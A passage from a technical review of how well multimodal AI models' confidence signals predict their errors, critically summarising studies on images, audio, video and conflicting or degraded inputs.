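Most of the models were overconfident at nearly every confidence level, so accuracy plus ECE again approximates their average stated confidence. For GPT-4.1, the sum is about 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. For o3, the sum falls from 78% to 67%, so its confidence seems to reflect that MathVision was harder. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain o3's low ECE, because on MathVista its ECE was about half that of the larger Qwen model, which was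 equally accurate.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to the models' ability to use images within their reasoning. These were the only two models in the study with that ability, and both come from OpenAI, so something else about their training could explain the result. The study also reports only calibration, so it doesn't show how consistently any of the models gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

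### The same problem as an image and as text

Most image benchmarks contain different questions from text benchmarks, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the image. Xuan and colleagues therefore also used IsoBench, which presents each problem both as an image and as text. For example, a mathematical function appears either as a graph or as an equation.

Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher with images than with text for nine of the ten models. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, it was 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text, and for GPT-4.1 it was 0.216 and 0.131. The exception was o3, with 0.037 for images and 0.081 for text. o3 and o4-mini also had the lowest ECEs of the ten with text, where reasoning with images should matter little, so at least part of their advantage in calibration doesn't seem to be specific to images.

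Much of the gap between images and text reflects a difference in accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the larger Qwen model was right 60.3% of the time with images and had an ECE of 0.353, which implies an average confidence of about 96%. With text its ECE was 0.008, which would be consistent with a similar stated confidence and nearly perfect accuracy. The images made the problems much harder, but the model's confidence apparently did not fall. The same model was also severely overconfident with text on the games problems, which include chess puzzles. Its ECE there was 0.534 with text and 0.724 with images.

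Printing the whole question inside the image made both accuracy and calibration worse, even for o3 and o4-mini. A two-stage prompt helped a little. The model first described the image and rated its confidence in the description, then solved the problem and rated its confidence in the answer. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B on IsoBench images, this lowered ECE from 0.431 to 0.365, but accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which accounts for about half of the drop in ECE.

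Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, compared text and images in a different task. They gave 14 models a science problem, its correct final answer and another model's solution, and asked for the probability that each step was correct. Of the 1,200 problems, 215 had no image, 823 had one and 162 had several. They measured sensitivity as the average probability given to correct steps minus the average given to faulty ones, averaged over seven types of error.

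Most models had the highest sensitivity on problems with several images, while calibration differed little between the three groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the richer visual context helped. But each group contained different problems, so the faulty steps in the multi-image group may have been easier to spot.

Their calibration score is also hard to interpret, because it penalises the difference between ECE on correct steps and ECE on faulty ones. Suppose a judge gives every step a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 90% of the steps are correct. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE is 0.1 on the correct steps and 0.9 on the faulty ones, so it receives a large penalty.

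In 13 of the 14 models, probability fell less for steps that misread an image than for steps with faulty reasoning. For GPT-4o, it fell 22 points for misreadings and 35 for faulty reasoning. The falls were 9 and 28 points for Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and large for both types of error, at 49 and 54 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having the correct final answer may have helped the models find faulty reasoning more than it helped them find misreadings, so these differences may not hold when a model rates its own answer.

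### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, measured discrimination for seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They compared the token probability of the chosen option's label with the probability that the model stated for that option. On three of the sets, token probabilities had the higher AUROC for every model. The averages over the seven models are:

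| Question set | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ConBench | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMStar | 0.68 | 0.54 |

This matches the earlier results for text models that answer directly. On MMMU-Pro, however, four open models showed the opposite pattern. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than their token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.78 compared with 0.32 to 0.57.

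Some of these results look unreliable. Dang and colleagues report one statistic both in raw form and rescaled by the model's accuracy, so readers can work out the accuracy. On AI2D, a set of diagram questions, the implied accuracy is 21% for GPT-4o and 79% for the much smaller MiniCPM-V 2.6. A script probably matched GPT-4o's answers to the wrong options. If so, GPT-4o's token-probability AUROC of 0.53 on that set means little. On MMMU-Pro, the implied accuracy is 54% for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 but 29% for the newer and larger InternVL3.5, which casts some doubt on the reversal too.

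Another problem is that the researchers recorded a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever a model left its confidence out. They describe Qwen2.5-VL 7B as severely overconfident on MMBench, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.376, but at least two thirds of that error must come from answers whose recorded confidence was too low. The model's implied accuracy there is 88%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE. The filled-in 50s could account for the rest if there were many of them. They could also explain why stated confidence sometimes ranked this model's answers worse than chance.

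### Degraded photographs

In the study of food photographs discussed earlier, Ferdous tested a second small model, SmolVLM, alongside Qwen2-VL-2B. Ferdous degraded each photograph with compression, motion blur, darkening, glare, rotation or downscaling, each at three strengths, and every question had four options. The paper's main conclusion is that Qwen's stated confidence detected errors about as well as chance, while its token probabilities detected them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

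The table gives the published AUROCs for Qwen, with the approximate number of errors behind each.

| Photographs | Errors in about 100 | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Slightly darkened | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Rotated by 20° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Heavily compressed | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavily blurred | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavily downscaled | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
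| Moderately darkened | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severely darkened | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The top three rows provide almost no evidence about errors in general, because each AUROC rests on a single error, and the model could have misidentified the same photograph each time. Yet these are three of the four conditions in which Ferdous describes the difference between the signals as statistically robust.

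The rows with 7 to 13 errors provide much better support. In those rows, token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence. With that many errors, an uninformative signal's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 to 0.11, so the token-probability results are far above chance. Stated confidence was clearly weaker, but the results under glare suggest it wasn't always useless.

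On the darkest photographs, Qwen's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. That was 77 points lower than on clean photographs, but mean token-probability confidence dropped by less than 6 points and mean stated confidence by less than 3. Ferdous concludes that both signals failed, which is true of their averages. A system with a confidence threshold chosen on clean photographs would have accepted many of its answers about the darkest ones.

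The low AUROC for token probabilities is weaker evidence against them. If most of the right answers were lucky guesses, no signal could have separated them from the wrong ones. SmolVLM provides a fairer test because it still got 42% right in the dark, and its token-probability AUROC was only 0.54. Oddly, Qwen's stated confidence did better in the dark than the main conclusion implies. Its AUROC was 0.68, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.80 that excludes chance, and this estimate rests on far more errors than any other row's.

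Temperature scaling worsened Qwen's calibration on the darkest photographs, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous had fitted the scaling on clean photographs, where Qwen stated about 90% confidence but was nearly always right, so the scaling raised Qwen's confidence. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, which makes more sense than relying on a confidence threshold.

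The comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities comes from one model and one prompt. SmolVLM rarely stated its confidence. The best of three prompts produced a readable number in one of five trials, and otherwise the model replied with only the name of a dish. Its token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96 across 19 conditions, and some of the intervals were too wide to distinguish the results from chance.

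### Training separate visual and reasoning confidences

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to report the two sources of error separately. The model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then reasons towards an answer and rates its confidence in the reasoning. If v is the visual confidence and r the reasoning confidence, both between 0 and 1, the confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

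confidence = 2 × v × r ÷ (v + r)

When v is 0.9 and r is 0.3, their harmonic mean is 0.45 and their ordinary average is 0.60. The researchers chose the harmonic mean because it gives the lower number more influence. But if v and r were the actual chances of reading and reasoning correctly, they should be multiplied, which gives 0.27. When both are 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.9 and the product is 0.81. Training can compensate for this overestimate by lowering v and r, but they then no longer measure the chance that each stage is correct.

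The training uses reinforcement learning. It rewards right answers and penalises the squared difference between the combined confidence and the outcome. Visual confidence needs its own target, and the training data don't record whether each description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate this in three steps:

1. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the model's description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
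2. They measure the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. Low entropy suggests that the model isn't torn between several descriptions.
3. They subtract the logarithm of the entropy from the logarithm of the change, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with others in the same training batch.

This estimate had an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged right or wrong, so it is a useful but fairly noisy substitute for a label. The rescaling also makes it relative, so the targets in a batch would still be centred on about 0.5 even if the model became much better at reading every image.

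The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B. The single-confidence method rewards right answers and calibrated confidence without separating the two sources of error.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Single confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
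| Two confidences with a visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two confidence scores made almost no difference by itself. The improvement came from training the visual confidence score toward a target. The full method also penalizes uncertain parts of the description more heavily when the answer is wrong.

The researchers also removed the images from a set of mathematics problems, which made them impossible to answer properly. The original model's average stated confidence fell from 93% with the images to 70% without them. After the full training, it fell from 83% to 22%, so the trained model was much better at detecting that the images were missing. In a separate check, the researchers labelled answers to 1,000 problems by hand. They found that training had substantially lowered visual confidence when the model misread the image, but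 kept it fairly high when the model read the image correctly.

### Does confidence depend on what the model wrote?

A model could learn that certain kinds of problems are hard and lower its confidence on those, without checking its own description or reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested for this in the models trained with VL-Calibration. Their ECE and AUROC figures for those models match those Xiao and colleagues published, apart from averages over fewer benchmarks, so they don't independently replicate the improvement. The study adds experiments on the text between the question and the confidence rating.

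In one experiment, the researchers replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and left the rest unchanged. They compared the model's probabilities for each confidence rating before and after the replacement. The table shows how often the probabilities barely changed for the 4-billion-parameter model, with ranges across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Text replaced | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
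|---|---|---|
| Image description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that calibration training can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its written reasoning. After training, a larger share of confidence changes fell below their cut-off, but the size of this increase is doubtful because they averaged the changes in the trained model's visual and reasoning confidences. If a new image description alters only the visual confidence, as it arguably should, averaging halves the measured change and makes it more likely to fall below the cut-off. The original model had only one confidence, so its results didn't have this problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share for image descriptions was already 64% to 73% before training and rose only to 70% to 79%.

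The team also blocked the model from seeing any of its own text when it rated its confidence. In the original 4-billion-parameter model, average confidence was 0.043 higher with the text than without it. In the trained model, it was 0.012 lower with the text. Yang and colleagues interpret a difference near zero as a sign that the model ignores its text, but opposite effects on different questions could also cancel out in the average. If reading the text raised confidence by 0.2 on half the questions and lowered it by 0.2 on the other half, the average difference would be zero.

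Their comparison of good and flawed text avoids this problem. A larger model wrote a correct solution to each problem, and the researchers then added one error, such as a wrong colour or count in the image description. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence was only 0.053 higher for the correct versions, and the original model's was 0.059 higher. Errors in the image description had the smallest effect, which fits the ConfProBench finding that models are less sensitive to misreadings.

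When the researchers altered the description or reasoning, they left the final answer correct, so even a careful model might not have become much less confident in that answer. But the trained model's visual confidence should have fallen when the description was wrong, because it is meant to rate the description.

The models' confidence also did not consistently fall after they expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". It changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one. The trained model's AUROC of about 0.76 must therefore depend largely on something other than reviewing what it wrote. The model could be responding directly to the image and the question, since removing the image lowered its confidence so much.

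### Confidence when difficulty is fixed

The earlier results on English text questions suggested that confidence may mostly separate easy questions from hard ones. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using simple images whose difficulty they could control. The models judged which of two noisy patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or round.

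Each judgement was easier or harder depending on the size of the real difference between the patches or circles, which the researchers call the stimulus strength. At each strength, they varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the exact noise pattern or the position of a circle. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, then tested whether it predicted correctness among images of similar strength.

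For Gemma 3 12B, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy | Odds ratio at fixed strength | AUROC, strength alone | AUROC, strength and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 90.3% | 1.73 | 0.881 | 0.914 |
| Size | 61.1% | 1.70 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 80.0% | 1.33 | 0.740 | 0.810 |

The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a right answer are multiplied when the score gap increases by one unit. With an odds ratio of 1.73, if answers at one gap are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), answers at a gap one unit larger are right 87% of the time (6.9 to 1). The odds-ratio analysis grouped strengths into four broad bins, so some variation in difficulty remained within each bin. However, adding confidence to the ungrouped strength also improved the AUROC.

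A bias toward one answer can produce the same pattern. In the size task, Gemma was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger. At any given strength, this bias would make it more accurate and more confident when the upper circle was larger, and less accurate and less confident when it wasn't. The researchers repeated the analysis relative to Gemma's point of indifference, and confidence still predicted correctness. The contrast task gives the cleanest evidence because the bias there was small.

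They also looked for a pattern that neuroscientists have found in animals and people, in which confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones as the stimulus gets stronger. Confidence in wrong answers should fall because a strong stimulus usually leads to an error only when noise pushes the judgement just past the boundary between answers. Gemma 3 showed this pattern on the size and shape tasks, but on the contrast task its confidence in wrong answers stayed flat. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash showed the full pattern on the perceptual tasks the researchers analysed. They cut Gemini's reasoning off at 90% of its length to read the scores before these became extreme.

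Qwen also used this signal to withhold answers, but it withheld far too many. After it judged the contrast of two patches, the researchers told it to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% overall.

The results were weaker for more complicated pictures. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemini about the number or presence of objects in computer-generated scenes, which they blurred to different degrees. Using confidence as well as blur to predict correctness raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but confidence in wrong answers no longer fell as the images became clearer. For Qwen, the researchers used only questions whose correct answer was "yes", because the model strongly favored that answer. Every right answer was therefore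 "yes" and every error "no", so the preference alone could have made right answers more confident. Gemini had no comparable preference, and the researchers kept questions with either correct answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.632 to 0.703 for counting and from 0.673 to 0.703 for the presence of objects.

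## The link in audio, video and mixed inputs

A model that answers questions about a recording can mishear it, just as a vision-language model can misread a chart. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, made the first systematic comparison of confidence signals for audio question-answering models. A few months later, Grace and Wang (2026) ran a larger one in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*. Both studies used AUROC to measure discrimination on questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, but their findings on token probabilities conflict.

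### Two rankings of the same signals

Kuan and colleagues tested three open models on six benchmarks. On the four general benchmarks, token probabilities usually did worse than comparing ten sampled answers or having the model check its own answer. Grace and Wang tested four open models on five benchmarks and found that the simplest signal, the probability of the reply's first token, was the best overall. Its mean AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.708 for the entropy of ten sampled answers, and it was ahead in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

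The studies share two models, Audio Flamingo 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, and the four general benchmarks. The table averages the AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Signal | Kuan and colleagues | Grace and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.64 (whole replies) | 0.79 (first token) |
| Model checks its own answer | 0.72 | 0.58 |

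The sampling results agree closely, differing by less than 0.05 in every combination. The token results differ because Kuan and colleagues averaged over every token in ten sampled replies, including wording unrelated to the choice of answer, whereas Grace and Wang told the models to begin with the option letter, so the first token was the choice itself.

This also suggests why sampling did worse in all 20 combinations. If a reply starts with the answer letter, ten sampled answers are little more than ten draws from the first token's probabilities, so sampling only roughly estimates what the researcher could read exactly. A letter with a probability of 0.90 will come up in all ten samples about 35% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.98 about 82% of the time. When all ten samples match, the entropy is zero whether the probability was 0.90 or 0.98. The result is useful for multiple-choice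 tests, since reading the first token's probabilities takes no extra computation, but it is little evidence about longer answers.

The self-check results are harder to reconcile. For Qwen2.5-Omni on MMAU, a broad test of speech, sounds and music, Kuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82, while Grace and Wang report 0.58, even though they based one of their two prompts on the earlier study. Kuan and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false" to add up to 1, and there may be other differences in how the two teams read the model's reply.

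In their other prompt, Grace and Wang asked the model whether the audio supported the answer. The widest spread of results in the study came from using this prompt on AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that the recording can't answer. The AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Omni, far higher than with that model's first-token probability, but 0.27 for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. Phi-4 may have rated abstentions as unsupported by the audio even when abstaining was correct, as it is for many of these questions.

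The order of the options can also affect results on AQUA-Bench, which always lists abstention as option E. Audio Flamingo 3 seems to avoid that letter. When Grace and Wang moved the correct answer through every position, the model was right 19.7% of the time at E and 54.5% at A to D. Using the benchmark's own protocol, Kuan and colleagues found an accuracy of 18% and an AUROC of 0.82 for sampled entropy. With the positions averaged, accuracy was 55.5% and AUROC was 0.65.

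### Audio questions without answer options

Grace and Wang then removed the options from four benchmarks and had a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, judge the free-form answers. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best signals, with mean AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.70, were the highest entropy at any token of the reply, the share of sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer, and semantic entropy. First-token entropy did slightly worse, at 0.68, since a free-form answer can go wrong after its first word.

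The averages hide a change in the order of the benchmarks. The AUROCs below are means over the four models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | AUROC with options (first token) | AUROC without (semantic entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 69.6% | 29.3% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| MMSU (details of spoken language) | 57.1% | 29.5% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MMAR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.9% | 28.2% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
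| AQUA-Bench (some unanswerable) | 49.9% | 59.4% | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Confidence was most informative on MMAU and least informative on AQUA-Bench when questions included answer options, but the order reversed without them. A researcher who used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the kind of audio question for which confidence is most informative.

Some of this may come from the grading and the choice of questions. If a tenth of the judge's "right" labels and a tenth of its "wrong" ones were random errors, a true AUROC of 0.75 would be measured as 0.70, a drop about as large as the average fall. Grace and Wang also dropped questions that made no sense without options. On AQUA-Bench, they added a hint about abstaining to the prompt only for questions that didn't match the recording, which may explain part of the rise in accuracy there.

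### Removing the audio or the question

Grace and Wang tested what confidence depends on by removing either the audio or the question from the multiple-choice items, leaving the options in place. Without the question, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, from 57.7% to 54.2%, and the AUROC of first-token probability fell by 0.010. Without the audio, accuracy fell by 17.8 points and AUROC by 0.108. Averaged over several signals, AUROC fell by 0.010 without the question and by 0.101 without the audio.

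The question mattered so little because a model can often infer it from the answer options. Given a recording of barking and the options "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can guess what the question was. Grace and Wang conclude that uncertainty depends much more on the audio than on the question's text. That is true of these benchmarks but may not be true of questions whose options reveal less.

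The fall in AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that confidence got worse at its job. Losing the audio forces the model to guess more often, and lucky guesses limit the AUROC of any signal, as with the darkest food photographs. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and that its confidence perfectly separates the two cases. If p is its accuracy and g is the chance of a lucky guess, then:

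share of questions it knows: k = (p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

highest possible AUROC = 0.5 + k ÷ (2p)

The second line follows because known answers always rank above wrong answers, while lucky guesses tie with wrong answers. With four options, g is 0.25, and the highest possible AUROC is 0.88 with everything present, 0.86 without the question and 0.75 without the audio. These drops of about 0.02 and 0.13 are close to those observed, so extra guessing could explain the whole effect. The calculation leaves out partial knowledge, which real models also have.

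More worryingly, average confidence changed little when the audio was removed. The entropy of the sampled answers rose by only about a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.67, while accuracy dropped from 58% to 40%. Before its extra training, the vision-language model in the VL-Calibration study had a similar problem with missing images.

Guessing also complicates a comparison between hearing and reasoning. Kuan and colleagues split two of their benchmarks into perception and reasoning questions. Sampled entropy had a higher AUROC on the reasoning questions for all three models on both benchmarks, which resembles the finding that models are less sensitive to misread images than to faulty reasoning. But the models were also more accurate on the reasoning questions. On MMSU, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B answered 79% of the reasoning questions correctly and only 45% of the perception questions. If it guessed at random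 among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, the highest possible AUROCs would be 0.96 for reasoning and 0.80 for perception. The observed AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.73, a smaller difference.

Grace and Wang tried to separate answers based on the audio from guesses, using a signal that compares the probability of the model's answer with and without sound. If the chosen option has probability a with the audio and s with silence, the signal is a × (a − s). An answer that goes from 0.3 with silence to 0.8 with audio scores 0.40, while one that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 scores 0.08. On SAKURA, whose questions require one or more steps of reasoning about a recording, the signal had a mean AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for first-token probability. On MMAU, its mean AUROC was only 0.65, compared with 0.83 for first-token probability. The signal gives a low score to any answer the model could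 have worked out from the text, even if the answer is right.

### Using confidence to improve audio answers

Kuan and colleagues had a model answer directly first, then describe the recording and reason step by step only if the uncertainty of its direct answer passed a threshold. On MMAU, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy from 71% to 76%. That was slightly above the 75% it got by reasoning about every question, and it took 41% as many tokens. On MMAR, reasoning about every question lowered accuracy from 59% to 54%, and the selective method got 58%. The benefit therefore depended on whether reasoning was more accurate than answering directly.

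Models became less accurate when shown their own uncertainty scores. Grace and Wang gave each model its previous answer and a score, and asked it to revise the answer if necessary. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points with the numerical score, and by as much as 24 points when the models also reasoned before revising. The scores could identify errors fairly well, but the models couldn't use them to improve their answers.

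### When agreement fails for one model on one modality

The audio studies tested only audio, so they can't show whether a signal works better on sounds than on pictures. Ghinassi and colleagues used UNO-Bench, which has separate sets of questions about audio, visual material and the two together. They measured sampling agreement over six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. They also tested self-probing, in which the model sees its answer again and estimates the probability that it is correct. The AUROCs were:

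| Questions | Agreement, Gemini | Agreement, MiniCPM | Self-probing, Gemini | Self-probing, MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vision only | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Both, multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Both, open answers | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Averaged over the two models, agreement has an AUROC of 0.59 on audio and 0.70 on vision. That looks like a modality effect, with agreement working less well on sound. But it describes neither model. Moving from vision to audio lowered Gemini's AUROC by 0.27 and raised MiniCPM's by 0.05. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the two changes:

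interaction = (0.45 − 0.72) − (0.72 − 0.68) ≈ −0.32

The unrounded figures give −0.32. The same calculation for self-probing gives −0.03, so the interaction also depends on the signal. With Gemini, self-probing was similarly mediocre on audio and images.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model's answers agreed more when they were wrong. Suppose all six replies agree on 60% of the questions a model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, and four of the six agree on the rest. The AUROC is then 0.45. This could happen if the model mishears certain recordings the same way in all six replies, while its replies vary on harder questions that it gets right.

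Repeated mishearing doesn't fully explain Gemini's result. If Gemini kept giving the same wrong answer, its six replies would also be close together in meaning, and any measure of their spread would fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. But Ghinassi and colleagues tried two such measures, based on the distances between numerical representations of the answers, and both had an AUROC of 0.67 on Gemini's audio answers. Among questions with the same level of agreement, the spread of the answers still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of about 0.75.

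All the signals that fell below 0.5 also rely on a separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, to group the six replies by meaning. Every signal that skipped this step stayed above 0.5. If Qwen often put equivalent right answers into different groups, agreement would look low on questions that Gemini got right. The researchers attribute the failure to Gemini's own answers. Qwen caused no such problem with MiniCPM's answers, so grouping errors could explain the failure only if they depended on how Gemini worded its audio answers, which is possible but unproven.

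There is also some doubt about whether the signal is reversed. If Gemini was right on about 80% of the 1,000 audio questions, an uninformative signal's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which puts 0.45 roughly two standard deviations below chance. The evidence that agreement was uninformative on audio questions is much stronger than the evidence that it was reversed. Either way, a developer who checked agreement on visual questions and then used it to select audio answers for human review would do no better than picking them at random, and possibly worse.

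Two models are too few to say how common such interactions are. The four sets also contain different questions, so a difference between audio and vision may partly be due to the questions. That concern applies less to the interaction, because both models answered the same questions.

### Conflicting inputs

A model that receives several inputs at once can also find that they disagree. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, built 255 questions around things that a person can recognise from video, sound or a written description, such as a barking dog. Each question works as follows:

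1. All three inputs begin by showing the same thing.
2. The researchers replace one, two or all three with material about something else, such as a ringing bell.
3. The model picks one of five answers, one of which is to abstain.
4. Human annotators decide which answer the available evidence supports.

When two inputs were replaced, the annotators nearly always kept the original answer, presumably because only the remaining input matched any of the options. When all three were replaced, they abstained in about 98% of cases. The table gives results in percentages for three of the models when they answered directly, on the version of the benchmark with synthetic video and sound.

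| Model | Measure | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Accuracy | 96.5 | 91.0 | 70.5 | 60.0 |
| | Confidence | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Accuracy | 91.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| | Confidence | 94.9 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | Accuracy | 91.0 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 16.1 |
| | Confidence | 93.2 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 72.8 |

Confidence here is the token probability of the chosen answer. Gemini's is calculated over all possible tokens and the other two models' over only the five options, so changes within each model are more informative than the levels, which aren't directly comparable. As the researchers replaced more inputs, every model's confidence fell much more slowly than its accuracy. VideoLLaMA2 was 57 points overconfident with all three inputs replaced, because it rarely abstained.

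Al Nazi and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 the most extreme case because its confidence fell by barely a point while its accuracy fell by 26 points. This is very poor calibration. But its average doubt (100% minus its confidence) rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, and to 3.1% when all three inputs were replaced, a tenfold increase overall. A system that treated 99% as low confidence might still catch some of these errors. The averages don't show how many, because high doubt about a few answers and slight doubt about all of them could produce the same figure.

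When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, confidence stayed at 98% or higher in six of the eight models, however many inputs conflicted. They say that reasoning amplifies overconfidence. But as with text questions, confidence was high partly because they read the probabilities after the model had already argued for an answer.

The models' accuracy also depended more on the text than on the video or audio. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the audio. Average accuracy was 79.6% when only the text was left unaltered and 36.4% when only the audio was. High confidence in such a model may mostly reflect a clear written description. The descriptions may also have contained more detail than the recordings, though people recognised the subject equally well from each.

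### Damaged inputs

Real recordings are more often damaged than contradictory. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 273 questions that combined text, sound, and pictures or video, then deleted words, added visual noise or silenced parts of the audio. Four of the models they tested rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The table compares intact inputs with the most harmful combination of damage to all three types of input.

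| Model | ECE, intact | ECE, damaged | Wrong answers with high confidence, intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.042 | 0.083 | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.051 | 0.109 | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.064 | 0.111 | 18.6% | 33.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.076 | 0.119 | 23.4% | 35.2% |

Calibration worsened in all four models, and a larger share of their errors came with high confidence. Kang and colleagues call these high-confidence errors silent failures. Even with all three inputs damaged, about two thirds or more of the wrong answers still had low or medium confidence. The ratings therefore gave more warning of errors than Gemini 2.5's token probabilities did in the test with conflicting inputs, though this comparison is loose because the models, signals and questions all differ. The table also doesn't include how many right answers had high confidence,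 so we can't tell whether the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The figures for intact inputs are based on few errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 84% of the intact questions correctly and about 43 incorrectly, so the 11.5% figure represents only five wrong answers.

Damage can also make the answer key wrong. Human checkers found the original answer still defensible for 99.3% of the intact questions they examined, but for only 84.8% of those with the worst damage to all three inputs. Some of the confident "errors" may therefore have been reasonable answers to a changed question, and the rise in such errors could be smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues repeated their accuracy analysis on questions whose original answers remained defensible, and the models still lost about 11 points more than people did, so the fall in accuracy is real.

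### Answer options in the form of video

The modality of the answer options can matter as much as the modality of the question. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a video and asked what happened just before or after a certain action. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.9% of the time when the four options were written, but only 30.0% of the time when they were short sequences of frames. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8% with frames, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

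The two versions weren't equally hard. Two of the wrong visual options showed frames from the same video reversed or shuffled, while the corresponding written options described other videos. People scored only 44% with the visual options. However, when Chakraborty and colleagues made the written options harder, Gemini still scored 71.5%. In its written reasoning, Gemini sometimes identified the correct sequence and then gave the letter of a different one, which may be one cause of the gap. Written options aren't always easier. In a test of predicting how stacked blocks would move, Gemini's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.1% when captions replaced the visual options.

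These results measure accuracy, but they imply a limit on how well any confidence signal could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The calculation used for the missing audio gives a highest possible AUROC of 0.94 when a model answers 73.9% of four-option questions correctly, and 0.61 when it answers 30.0% correctly. A study that measured confidence with both kinds of option would probably find a much weaker link for video, even if the model's confidence showed exactly which answers were guesses.

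## Designing a replication across models, tasks and modalities

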